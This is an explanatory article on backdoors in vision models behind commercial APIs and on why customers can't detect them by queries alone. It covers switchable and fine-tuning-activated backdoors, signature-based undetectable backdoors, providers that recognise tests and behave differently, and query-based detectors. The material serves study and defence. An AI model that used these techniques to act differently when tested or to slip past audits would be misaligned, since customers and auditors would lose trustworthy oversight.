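Yang and colleagues tried to detect SWARM with SCALE-UP, which checks whether an image keeps its label as its pixels get brighter. On four datasets, with 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered images each, the average AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. They conclude that the attack is undetectable.

That conclusion is too strong, because the switch was off while SCALE-UP ran. In that mode, the model had been trained to treat triggered and clean images alike, so there was no active backdoor to find. The result confirms that the off mode works as intended, but not whether SCALE-UP would catch the backdoor with the switch on. The same applies to the test of TeCo, which compares how well an image keeps its label under different kinds of damage.

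SCALE-UP also did no better against WaNet, an older attack that slightly warps the image and has no switch. A score near 0.5 in this experiment therefore doesn't have to come from the switch. WaNet's trigger often failed when the attack could change only the prompt, so many of the supposedly triggered images may have behaved like clean ones.

The researchers also ran the SCALE-UP detector with the switch off and the attack with the switch on. The attack succeeded on 61.75% of the images that SCALE-UP had passed as clean. A customer would be in this situation if they screened a photo with one set of requests and then sent it again for the real decision. The provider could turn the switch on after the screening, which it might recognise because such detectors send many altered copies of the same photo.

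An active backdoor may be easier to find. When Yang and colleagues plotted embeddings with the backdoor switched on, triggered images clustered together, while ordinary images stayed in separate groups by class. A detector that works on embeddings could look for this pattern.

Research on robots supports the distinction between hiding a backdoor and turning it off. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) planted backdoors in models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. One word at the end of the instruction helps activate the backdoor, and another suppresses it even when the physical trigger is present. Two versions of the attack succeeded 63% to 71% of the time when active and never when suppressed. Two detectors mostly missed the active backdoor. Two other tests flagged it on both datasets, one by repeating the same triggered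 input and the other by comparing the robot's movements with normal ones. Robot movements contain far more information than a single label, so a vision API's customer shouldn't expect the same success.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether users could remove SWARM with NAD and I-BAU, two methods that retrain a model to remove a backdoor. After users retuned the prompt on 1,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time. This is more informative than the detection result because it shows that the switch token still works after the rest of the prompt has changed. But a customer who pays per query can't retune the prompt, since the provider holds it.

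The researchers argue that because testing takes resources, customers won't do it often, so a test will rarely coincide with an attack. Suppose the provider turns the backdoor on for one random hour a week, and the customer runs a short test at a random moment every week. Over a year, the chance that at least one test falls in an active hour is 1 − (167/168)^52, or about 27%. To detect the backdoor, that test would also have to include an image with the right trigger. If the server adds the switch token only to requests from the attacker's account, tests from the customer's account have no chance of detecting it.

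### Other ways to separate the test from the attack

Since 2025, researchers have found several other ways to make a model behave well in tests but badly in use. In some of these attacks, an honest provider turns the backdoor on by accident.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker publishes a pre-trained model whose backdoor stays dormant until someone trains a visual prompt for it. To prepare the model, the attacker alternates between training a prompt, as the future victim would, and planting the backdoor while that prompt is in place. The victim later trains a different prompt on clean data, which activates the backdoor.

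On CIFAR-10, one such model gave the target answer for 98.7% of triggered images when given a prompt. Without a prompt, a backdoored model did so for 0.1% of triggered images, the same as a clean model. Six methods that inspect or repair a whole model were largely ineffective. A careful provider might still have noticed that accuracy on the model's original task had dropped from 76% to 72%, and that accuracy on CIFAR-10 after prompting was 91%, compared with 52% for a clean model. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was higher because the attacker had already trained the model on similar photos.

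*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack for full fine-tuning, which is harder because full fine-tuning changes all the weights. The attacker plants a backdoor, trains the model to stop responding to the trigger, and then publishes the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images brings the backdoor back. The attack succeeded up to 97% of the time, and fine-tuning raised its success rate by an average of 57 percentage points.

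The attacker needs a good guess about the provider's task and some images similar to the provider's. In one test, the attacker prepared a model with one collection of satellite photos, and the victim fine-tuned it on another. The trigger then made the model label 87% of the photos that didn't show a parking lot as "parking lot". Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, and six of them, including DECREE, were unreliable. The seventh could detect and repair the backdoor but only works on CLIP models. A provider that checks an encoder after downloading it therefore also needs to check the model it finally serves.

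VIPER, an attack by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, replaces the fixed prompt with a small network that generates new tokens for each image. The tokens improve accuracy on ordinary images (from 86.2% to 91.4% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes) and produce the target answer for every triggered image. The backdoor is always active, so a test with the right trigger would expose it at any time, whereas such a test would not always expose SWARM. The extra network adds only 0.06 milliseconds to each answer, far too little for a customer to notice over the internet.

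The hardware that runs a model can also switch a backdoor on or off. Processors round numbers in slightly different ways, and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes how an attacker could use these differences to make a model misclassify selected images only on certain devices. A provider that examines the model on a development machine would find nothing wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors that depend on the numerical precision of the calculation, so a mathematical proof that a network is safe may not hold when the network runs on the server.

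Another customer's request could also change the answer a customer gets, because servers often process several requests together to save time. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) demonstrates, with text models, a backdoor that lets one user overwrite the answer to someone else's request in the same group. If the affected customer sent the same request again and it was grouped with different requests, the answer could be normal.

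### When the provider recognises the test

A provider doesn't need any of these tricks if its server can distinguish a test from ordinary use. The server can choose a model, prompt or rule for each request based on the account, the time or the image. A new account that uploads 3,000 photos from a public benchmark in one night is easy to spot. Honest providers also vary what they serve, for example when they try out a new version on some customers. In both cases, good test results don't guarantee the same behavior in ordinary use.

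Researchers who study audits of online platforms have worked on this problem for years. Most look at fairness, for instance whether a lending model approves men and women at similar rates. The auditor sends queries and calculates the rates from the answers, so the platform has a reason to give the auditor fairer answers than it gives its users.

In at least one well-documented case, a company prepared for a regulator's searches. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, and Japanese regulators used it to look for scams. According to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation (Carrier Management, 2025), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. This removed some real scams, but it also made the library look cleaner to the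 regulators. A Meta spokesperson rejected a former employee's description of this as "regulatory theatre" and said the removals were part of genuine enforcement (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

A provider can pass a fairness audit by giving very few false answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an audit with 400 queries, split evenly between two groups. Changing one answer shifts a group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. If the gap between the groups is one point above the permitted limit, two false answers are enough to bring it down to the limit. If the auditor already knows the model's true answers to five of the 400 queries, and the provider doesn't know which five, the auditor has only about a 2.5% chance of catching at least one false answer.

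*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a platform can always find answers that look both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor considers plausible. An auditor should therefore use reference data that the platform hasn't seen. For the same reason, a customer learns more by testing the API with their own unpublished photos than with a public benchmark.

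Godinot and colleagues go further by hiding which queries the auditor checks. The platform has to answer a much larger set of queries in advance and commit to the answers, and the auditor then uses cryptography to read some of them in secret. A platform must falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, and in their experiments this often roughly doubled the chance of catching it. The method needs the platform's cooperation, which a regulator can demand but an ordinary customer usually can't.

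Knowing the right answers to ordinary images also wouldn't help an auditor much in catching SWARM. A platform that hides unfairness must give false answers to ordinary questions, so an auditor who knows some of the true answers might notice. But a provider with a switchable backdoor can answer every question truthfully with the switch off, and even with it on, ordinary images get nearly the same answers.

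*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) explains that some methods for manipulation-proof audits require a platform to stick to an answer once it has given it. A switchable backdoor like SWARM breaks this requirement because it can give two different answers to the same triggered image, depending on whether the switch is on.

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a platform that shows the auditor one model and its users another. They prove that an auditor with no other source of information can't detect this with any number of queries. They propose comparing the official answers with a source that the platform can't manipulate, such as data collected from what ordinary users see. In an experiment on census data, 127 such comparisons, within a total budget of 750 queries,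 gave a 70% chance of detection.

A customer can use part of this idea by sending test images through the same account as real work, at ordinary times and mixed with real photos. This makes it harder for the provider to treat the tests differently. But these tests can't reveal a switch that responds only to the attacker's account, because the customer never sees the answers that account receives. To rule out such a switch, the customer would need evidence from the server itself, such as attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code and model the server has loaded.

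## What sending queries cannot establish

Even if the provider runs the same model for every customer at all times, a customer who only sends queries can't show that the model has no backdoor. Ordinary images almost never contain the trigger, and there are far too many possible triggers to try. An attacker can also use cryptography to build a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

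### What a perfect test score proves

A customer might start by sending n images whose correct answers they know. Even if the model gets every one right, its true error rate p could still be above zero. The chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The customer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

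Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, but warns that finding no cases doesn't show that the drug is harmless. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked.

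With 100,000 images, the bound is 3/100,000, or one error in about 33,000 images. At Amazon's list price of $1 per 1,000 images, the queries cost $100, though labelling that many photos by hand would cost far more. In practice, no content filter classifies all 100,000 photos correctly. One that is 95% accurate makes about 5,000 mistakes, which tells the customer that its error rate is 5%, give or take 0.14 percentage points.

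This result is precise, but it applies only to images from the same source as the test images. Let r be the share of images in that source that contain the trigger, and q the attack success rate. The overall error rate is (1 − r)·p + r·q, where p now stands for the error rate on images without the trigger. Suppose r is one in a billion. A backdoor that always works adds one error per billion images, and the bound from 100,000 perfect answers is 30,000 times larger than that. The test result is almost equally compatible with a q of 0% and a q of 100%, because the chance that the sample contains even one triggered image is one in 10,000.

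An attacker has a strong reason to keep r this low, because a trigger that often appeared in ordinary photos would cause visible mistakes. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. The firm then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits of the loan amount to change so that the model approves them. The bank's random checks don't include applications with those digits.

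Checking live traffic is somewhat better, because it includes whatever the attacker is sending. If 100 of every million uploads carry a trigger, a random sample of 100,000 contains about ten. But a person has to look at each photo to notice that the filter got those ten wrong, and someone who reviews 1,000 uploads has slightly less than a 10% chance of seeing any that carry the trigger.

### Too many triggers to try

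The customer could instead add possible triggers to their own images. A colour patch of only 3 × 3 pixels, with eight bits for each pixel's red, green and blue values, has 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 bits, so it has 2^216 possible patterns, or about 10^65. The patch can also sit in 49,284 positions in a 224 × 224 pixel image, which raises the total to about 5 × 10^69. A service that had answered a billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have answered about 4 × 10^26.

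These numbers exaggerate the difficulty, because a trigger rarely has to match pixel for pixel. The real Post-it note that triggered the backdoor in Gu's traffic-sign model can't have been identical to the digital sticker used in training. If a model responds only to whether each colour value in the patch is high or low, there are 2^27 patterns, or about 134 million. Trying each one once would cost more than $33,000 even at Amazon's lowest price. The tester would still have to guess the patch's size and position and choose a photo from a class on which the backdoor works. A faint trigger spread over the whole image is much harder to guess. If each of the 150,528 colour values can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible triggers has more than 71,000 digits.

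Detectors therefore look for side effects of a backdoor. Training a model to respond to a small patch usually creates a shortcut that lets a small change move images from every other class into the target class. As Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the detector Neural Cleanse looks for this shortcut by searching for the smallest change that makes the model assign images to each class. It flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change. The search doesn't have to find the attacker's actual trigger, because any pattern that uses the shortcut is enough.

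Neural Cleanse uses the model's weights to improve its trigger pattern step by step, and DECREE does something similar for encoders. A tester who sees only scores has to estimate each step from many queries. Hard labels are even less informative, because the label stays the same until the pattern is good enough to change it.

Attackers can also try to avoid side effects. Choudhary and colleagues describe a cycle in which each new defence relies on traces left by current attacks, and the next attacks suppress those traces. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove that no detector can work against every attacker unless the number of possible inputs is very small. So every useful detector has to assume something about how the attacker works. They stress that detection can still succeed when the assumption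 is right.

### A backdoor that only the key holder can find

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build a backdoor that leaves no side effects in a model's answers. It uses a digital signature, which software companies also use to prove that an update comes from them. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to the message. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

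The attacker treats every image x as three pieces of data: a large part w that holds most of the picture, a single bit y that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and a space s for a signature. Let f be the clean model and f′ the backdoored one. The backdoored model first checks the signature with the public key, and then answers as follows:

- f′(x) = the answer encoded in y, if s is a valid signature of w and y
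- f′(x) = f(x), in all other cases

To get an explicit photo past the website's filter, the attacker sets y to "allow", signs w and y with the secret key, and writes the signature into s. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, so the attacker needs to control 513 bits of the image, including the one for y. They can use the last binary digit of 513 colour values, which changes each value by at most one step out of 255, and about half of the values already have the right digit. A photo of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so nobody would see the difference.

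Each photo needs its own trigger because the signature depends on the rest of the picture, so copying the 513 digits into another photo doesn't activate the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability: even someone who has collected many triggered images can't make a new one. In contrast, anyone who has seen a chequered-square trigger once can reuse it in other photos.

Queries can't find the backdoor if forging signatures is infeasible. A tester without the secret key who found an image on which f and f′ give different answers would have forged a signature, because the two models differ only on images that contain a valid one. Every image the tester can feasibly find therefore gets exactly the same answer from both models, including the score. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean services would also flag about 5% of services with this backdoor, so its AUROC is 0.5.

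The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. The construction works with essentially any secure signature scheme, so an attacker could replace one that turned out to be weak. The result also assumes that the tester has limited computing power, since someone with unlimited power could try every possible signature, and that the image has more bits than the signature.

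For a vision API, the signature also has to arrive intact. Shrinking or recompressing a photo changes the last digits of its colour values, which ruins the signature. A dishonest provider or intermediary can avoid this by checking the original file before resizing it. A supplier who controls only the encoder can't, because the encoder receives the resized image. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a variant that uses error-correcting codes to tolerate small changes. This might help such a supplier, but resizing is a large change.

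Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers. On ImageNet, the clean model was 80.11% accurate. The backdoored model was equally accurate on images with a misplaced signature, but 1.03% accurate on images with a valid one. One wrong pixel was enough to stop the backdoor from working. They got the same accuracies with Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, although its signatures were too long for the small photos in CIFAR-10.

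Their version is weaker than the original in that it signs only a short text and the image's correct label, so anyone who obtained a triggered image could copy its hidden data into another photo. Extracting the longer signature also took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image. Such a delay could in principle reveal the backdoor, because the proof covers only the answers and not the time they take. But a customer doesn't know how fast the service would be without a backdoor, and Ngo and colleagues expect better code to cut the delay.

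A leaked image would be more useful to the customer. Suppose a reviewer at the website finds an explicit photo that the filter has allowed. The reviewer resubmits it with one colour value changed by a single step, and the filter blocks it with a score of 0.97. A model without a backdoor would rarely change its answer so sharply after such a small edit. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the attacker made the signature, and the reviewer still couldn't use it to get any other photo through.

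### What the weights would reveal

Someone with white-box access could find the signature backdoor without any queries. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the steps that check the signature are plainly visible in the model. Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide them.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves that a backdoor can escape even a full inspection of the weights, but only for much simpler models. These models have one layer of random numbers that turns the input into features, followed by an output layer. The attacker trains the model exactly as the customer asked, on the customer's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The altered numbers look random but contain a faint regularity along one secret direction. In one version, adding this direction to an input reverses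 every feature and therefore the answer. Finding the regularity would require solving mathematical problems that experts believe are infeasible.

However, this backdoor is easy to copy, because the attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input. Anyone who sees an input with and without the pattern can work out the pattern and use it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in one version the key gives little advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

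Other researchers have tried to extend the result to larger models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers any neural network, provided that honest developers also scramble their models with a particular cryptographic technique before release. Its construction is purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. Their backdoor lets the attacker find two different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same.

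Choudhary and colleagues use models closest to those behind a commercial service. They start from an ordinary pre-trained classifier, such as a vision transformer, add a weak signal to its last layers, and cover the signal with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, while accuracy in their experiments fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They prove that telling the backdoored model from a clean one is at least as hard as a well-studied statistical problem, but they add the same kind of noise to the clean model in this proof. Eggen and colleagues object that such a model doesn't occur naturally. An inspector might therefore become suspicious of the noise itself, even without finding the backdoor. Eggen's team proposes a method without this noise, but they only conjecture that inspectors can't detect the resulting backdoor.

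It is therefore still open whether a provider could hide a backdoor in an ordinary vision model from an auditor who has the weights. The signature construction already shows that a provider can hide one from a customer who can only send queries. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for ways to disable a backdoor without first detecting it.

### Why poisoned labels are easier to defend against

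Most backdoors in the research literature rely on mislabelled training data rather than signatures. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that these backdoors can't have the one-sided protection of a signature, where the attacker can make triggers but the defender can't learn to recognise them.

In a poisoning attack, the model learns to tell which inputs contain a trigger only from labelled examples. If it ends up responding to new triggers and ignoring other inputs, it has learned the rule that separates them. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the defender fails, but so does the attacker, because the attacker's model never learns to respond to new triggers.

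Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacked models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, the attacked models largely memorised their training examples but scored 50% or 51% on new lists, which is chance, and the defender did no better. With three published attacks on text models, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

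This is good news for a provider that worries about poisoned training data. It helps an API customer very little, for several reasons:

- The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs. Finding these is the customer's main problem.
- Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and knows the training procedure. In one experiment, the defender used the weights to search for triggers and then labelled them by watching the model's response. This worked when the trigger consisted of a few strings of text, but mostly failed when it required ten.
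- The theorem excludes backdoors that rely on a check outside the model, such as a separate server that verifies signatures. A provider can easily run such a check.
- A dishonest provider doesn't have to use poisoned labels at all. It can edit the weights or add code, as in the signature construction.

The theorem is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. The argument doesn't depend on the type of network, so it should apply to vision models, but the experiments used only text.

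After an attack has come to light, if the website's staff had collected several hundred photos with the same chequered square, they could train a small classifier to spot the square in new uploads without needing the provider's weights. This would not work against a signature backdoor, because telling a valid signature from random digits requires the attacker's public key, which is inside the provider's system.

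### How much access an audit needs

Researchers disagree about how much auditors can learn from queries alone. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should get much more access. A system has so many possible inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the paper lists backdoors among the failures that such guessing is bad at finding. A query can prove that a failure exists, but ruling out failures with any finite number of queries requires further assumptions about the system.

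They also object that an auditor who only sends queries can't separately examine the parts of a system, such as the filters a provider places before or after the model. This matters for the signature backdoor because an auditor who could read the server's code would see a routine that looks for signatures in customers' photos, and could ask the provider what it is for.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the weights, internal activations and what they call outside-the-box access, which includes code, documentation and training data. With the training data, auditors could look for poisoned images. To protect trade secrets, a provider could let auditors run their own analyses on its servers without copying the model, or invite them to work in a secure room on its premises. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities,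 as a precedent. A government or a very large customer might obtain such access, but someone who spends $100 a month on queries almost certainly won't.

Even this access would not settle every case. Casper and colleagues concede that tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly. If Choudhary's result holds up, auditors could examine every weight of a classifier and still miss a backdoor. The strongest argument for deeper access is therefore that it exposes crude backdoors in the code and makes careful ones much harder to build.

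There is also a case for queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an answer from the running system is definite evidence of what that system does. Other kinds of evidence are less conclusive; for instance, an auditor who has inspected a set of weights still has to establish that the server uses them. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit and accepts that it isn't always enough. Google made a broader and less convincing claim to the European Union in 2021, saying that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

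It also proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor states beforehand what they are testing for. Queries work well for a customer who suspects a particular trigger. Suppose staff at the website hear a rumour that a chequered square in the lower right corner gets explicit photos past the filter. They take 300 explicit photos that the filter blocks, add the square to each, and resend them for 30 cents. If the filter still blocks all 300, the rule of three now applies to the trigger, because every image contains it, and they can be 95% confident that the square works on fewer than 1% of such photos. If 290 come back as "allow", the filter has a serious fault, whether or not anyone planted it. A clean result applies only to that square, in that corner, on similar photos.

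## Tests that judge the whole model from its answers

A customer who doesn't suspect any particular trigger can still look for the side effects that most backdoors leave in a model's answers. Several published detectors do this with queries alone. They send many test images and use the answers to classify the model as backdoored or clean. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prompting the Unseen* that such a test should come before any screening of individual images, because image detectors do no better than guessing when the model is clean.

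These tests work best against backdoors trained into a model with mislabelled images. They can't find a signature backdoor, and they miss a switchable one while the provider has it switched off.

### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse needs the model's weights to search for the smallest change that moves images into each class. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to run the same search with queries. Its detector, B3D, needs the model's score for every class.

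A candidate trigger in B3D consists of a mask m, which marks the pixels to overwrite, and a pattern p, which holds the new colours. For each class c, B3D tries to make this total as small as possible:

- L(c) + λ·|m|

L(c) is small when the model confidently assigns the altered images to class c, |m| is the number of overwritten pixels, and λ sets how much the trigger's size counts. At each step, B3D tries 50 random masks and 50 random patterns close to its current guess, then moves the guess towards those with lower totals. Once it has a trigger for every class, it flags the model if one trigger is much smaller than the rest.

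B3D judged 97.5% of the CIFAR-10 models correctly, all of the traffic-sign models and 96% of the ImageNet models, which is about as accurate as Neural Cleanse with access to the weights. These figures are slightly less impressive than they look because Dong and colleagues had planted backdoors in three quarters of the models, so a detector that always answered "backdoored" would have been right 75% of the time.

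Many services return only hard labels, which B3D can't use. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) describes a detector for this case. The detector mixes a photo with a real photo of the class under test until the label is about to change. It then sends 200 slightly altered copies and uses the labels they get to estimate roughly which pixels matter. This estimate guides a search for a small change that pushes the original photo into the class under test. The change spreads over the image for an ordinary class, but for a backdoor's target class it tends to concentrate where the trigger would sit, producing a sharp peak.

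One photo isn't enough to tell a target class from an ordinary class. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, 47% of the peaks for the target class were no higher than those for ordinary ones. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak from several photos. With six photos, the chance that all of the target class's peaks fall in the ordinary range is 0.47^6, or about 1%.

Guo and colleagues correctly identified 91.7% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 95.4% of clean ones. At these rates, if 1% of commercial services had a backdoor, only about one in six of the services flagged would have one.

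AEVA also loses accuracy when the trigger is large (14 × 14 pixels or more in a 64 × 64 image) or when three or more of ten classes are targets. Having many targets is a problem because AEVA, like B3D, flags a class only if it stands out from the others. It measures how far each class's result lies from the median, in units of the typical distance, and flags a class only if this index is above 4. If a model has only two classes, as a content filter that answers "allow" or "block" does, neither can stand out because the median is halfway between their results. The index is always about 0.67 for both, so AEVA would never flag the filter, even if it had a backdoor.

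*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by judging each class separately. The tester first chooses a kind of trigger, such as a small patch, a faint pattern over the whole image or a slight warping. DeBackdoor starts with a random trigger of that kind and makes one small change at a time, such as moving the patch or recolouring a pixel. It keeps changes that make the trigger work better and, early in the search, some that make it work worse, because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a mediocre trigger.

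The attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search, because most small changes don't flip any labels and so leave it exactly where it was. DeBackdoor uses a smoothed version. For each test image, let d be the score of the target class minus the highest score of any other class. The image then contributes

- 1 / (1 + e^(−kd))

where the constant k sets how sharply this value rises around d = 0. If a change lifts the target class's score from 0.10 to 0.15, no label flips, but the average over all images goes up a little and the search can continue in that direction. DeBackdoor normally flags the model if the best trigger for some class reaches an average above 95%.

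It separated clean and backdoored models perfectly in most tests, including those on the warping attack WaNet, where AEVA did little better than chance. It also caught every model that misclassified pictures of rams only when the rams stood in a green meadow, with no false alarms. The best of six other detectors, which had access to the weights, caught 62%.

The AUROC fell to 0.9 for patches on handwritten digits. Some of those triggers measured 10 × 10 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, and a patch that size can redraw another digit as an 8, so even a clean model would label it an 8. A perfect AUROC means only that some threshold would have separated the backdoored models from the clean ones. With LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise tailored to each image, the best triggers for one set of backdoored traffic-sign models averaged 59%, compared with 10% for clean models. The gap is clear, but the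 usual threshold of 95% would have missed at least a third of the backdoored models.

Popovic and colleagues compare their detector to antivirus software, which may miss kinds of attack that nobody has yet described. The detector's main attraction for a customer is that an alarm comes with a trigger, which the customer can then test on fresh photos, just as the website's staff could test the rumoured chequered square.

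### Mapping the model's decisions

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, don't search for a trigger and need only hard labels. Their detector draws a map of how the model labels images that lie between and around three clean photos. Suppose x₁ is a frog, x₂ a ship and x₃ a dog. The images on the map are

- x = x₁ + a·(x₂ − x₁) + b·(x₃ − x₁)

for different values of a and b. With both at zero, the image is the frog. With a = 1 and b = 0 it is the ship, and with both at one third it is an equal blend of all three. In mathematical terms, these images form a plane in the space of all possible images. Model X-ray lays a grid of 100 × 100 points over the plane, sends the image at each point to the model, and colours the point according to the label.

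In a clean model, the labels "frog", "ship" and "dog" cover large areas of the map. In a backdoored model, these areas shrink and the target class surrounds them. The target class filled 80% to 90% of the map in some backdoored models. Su and colleagues think the cause is the same shortcut to the target class that Neural Cleanse searches for.

The detector draws 20 maps from 60 photos, using three photos per map, and calculates the average share of a map that carries the labels of its three photos. A small share suggests a backdoor. A second version measures how evenly the labels divide each map, since a backdoored model tends to assign most of the map to one class.

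The first version had an average AUROC of 0.944 across seven attacks on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ten ImageNet classes. Its AUROC on the hardest attack was 0.861. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network, its average was 0.892.

The method depends on one class dominating the map. When Su and colleagues planted a backdoor that sent each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to its own target, the method's AUROC fell to 0.746. The second version's AUROC fell to 0.423, which is worse than guessing. Detection was also weaker when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training images instead of 10%, although some of the attacks also worked less well at 1%. Unlike the other attacks, WaNet made the starting photos' labels cover more of the map than in a clean model, so a customer who treated only a small share as a warning would pass that model as clean.

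Choosing the threshold is a bigger problem for a customer. Su and colleagues calculated thresholds from models they knew to be clean or backdoored, and got a share of 0.184 for CIFAR-10, 0.134 for traffic signs and 0.040 for CIFAR-100. A model whose maps had a share of 0.10 would therefore count as backdoored on the first two tasks and clean on the third. A customer testing a commercial model has no set of similar models to calculate the threshold from.

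The map also extends beyond the three photos, to about five times the distance between them. A pixel with the value 50 in the frog photo and 200 in the ship photo would have the value 800 at a = 5. A researcher with a local copy can feed such values into the model, but ordinary image files only hold values from 0 to 255. A customer would have to set anything below that range to 0 and anything above it to 255, which changes the map and could shift the threshold again.

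### Comparing the suspect with home-made models

One way to get reference models is to train them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained many stand-ins for the suspect model, called shadow models, and planted various kinds of backdoors in some of them. Their detector, MNTD, sends the same queries to every shadow model and trains a meta-classifier to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones by their scores. During this training, MNTD also adjusts the queries to make the two groups easier to tell apart. The meta-classifier then judges the suspect model by its answers to the same queries.

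Nearly all of this method's computation runs on the tester's own computer. Su and colleagues repeated the method with 1,024 clean and 1,024 backdoored shadow models. Preparation took more than 12 hours for CIFAR-10 and more than 20 for the ten ImageNet classes, but judging a finished CIFAR-10 model took 0.06 seconds.

Published results for MNTD differ widely. Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 against BadNets and 0.955 against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. Su and colleagues measured 0.525 against BadNets, and averages between 0.53 and 0.60 across seven attacks on each of four datasets. They attribute the poor results to differences between the attacks in the shadow models and those in the suspect models. A customer knows neither the provider's training data nor the attack, so the lower figures are probably closer to what a customer would get.

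MNTD is one of the few of these detectors that has been shown to work against an attacker who knows the detection method and the meta-classifier's weights. To counter such attackers, Xu and colleagues gave part of the meta-classifier random weights at test time and retrained the rest. The AUROC was then about 0.9.

BProm, Huang and colleagues' detector, needs far fewer shadow models. It surrounds each image with learned pixels, called a visual prompt, and tests how well the suspect model adapts to another task. In a backdoored model, the target class borders on every other class, because the trigger has to move images from all of them into it. Huang and colleagues argue that this distorted layout makes it harder to match the model's classes to those of a new task, so poor accuracy after prompting is a warning sign. When they raised the share of poisoned training images from 5% to 20%, the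 accuracy of one prompted CIFAR-10 model fell from 53% to 40%.

The full test has four steps:

1. The tester collects some clean images for the suspect's task and trains 20 shadow models on them, ten clean and ten with a backdoor.
2. The tester learns a prompt for each shadow model that adapts it to the new task.
3. The tester learns a prompt for the suspect as well, but with queries alone.
4. A meta-classifier learns from the prompted shadow models' scores which of them have backdoors, and then judges the suspect's scores.

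Training with 20 shadow models took 4.8 hours for ResNet18, a common small network. The average AUROC was 1.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on traffic signs, even though the backdoored shadow models were all made with the same simple attack and the backdoored suspects with eight different ones. Each average is based on 30 clean and 30 backdoored suspects per attack.

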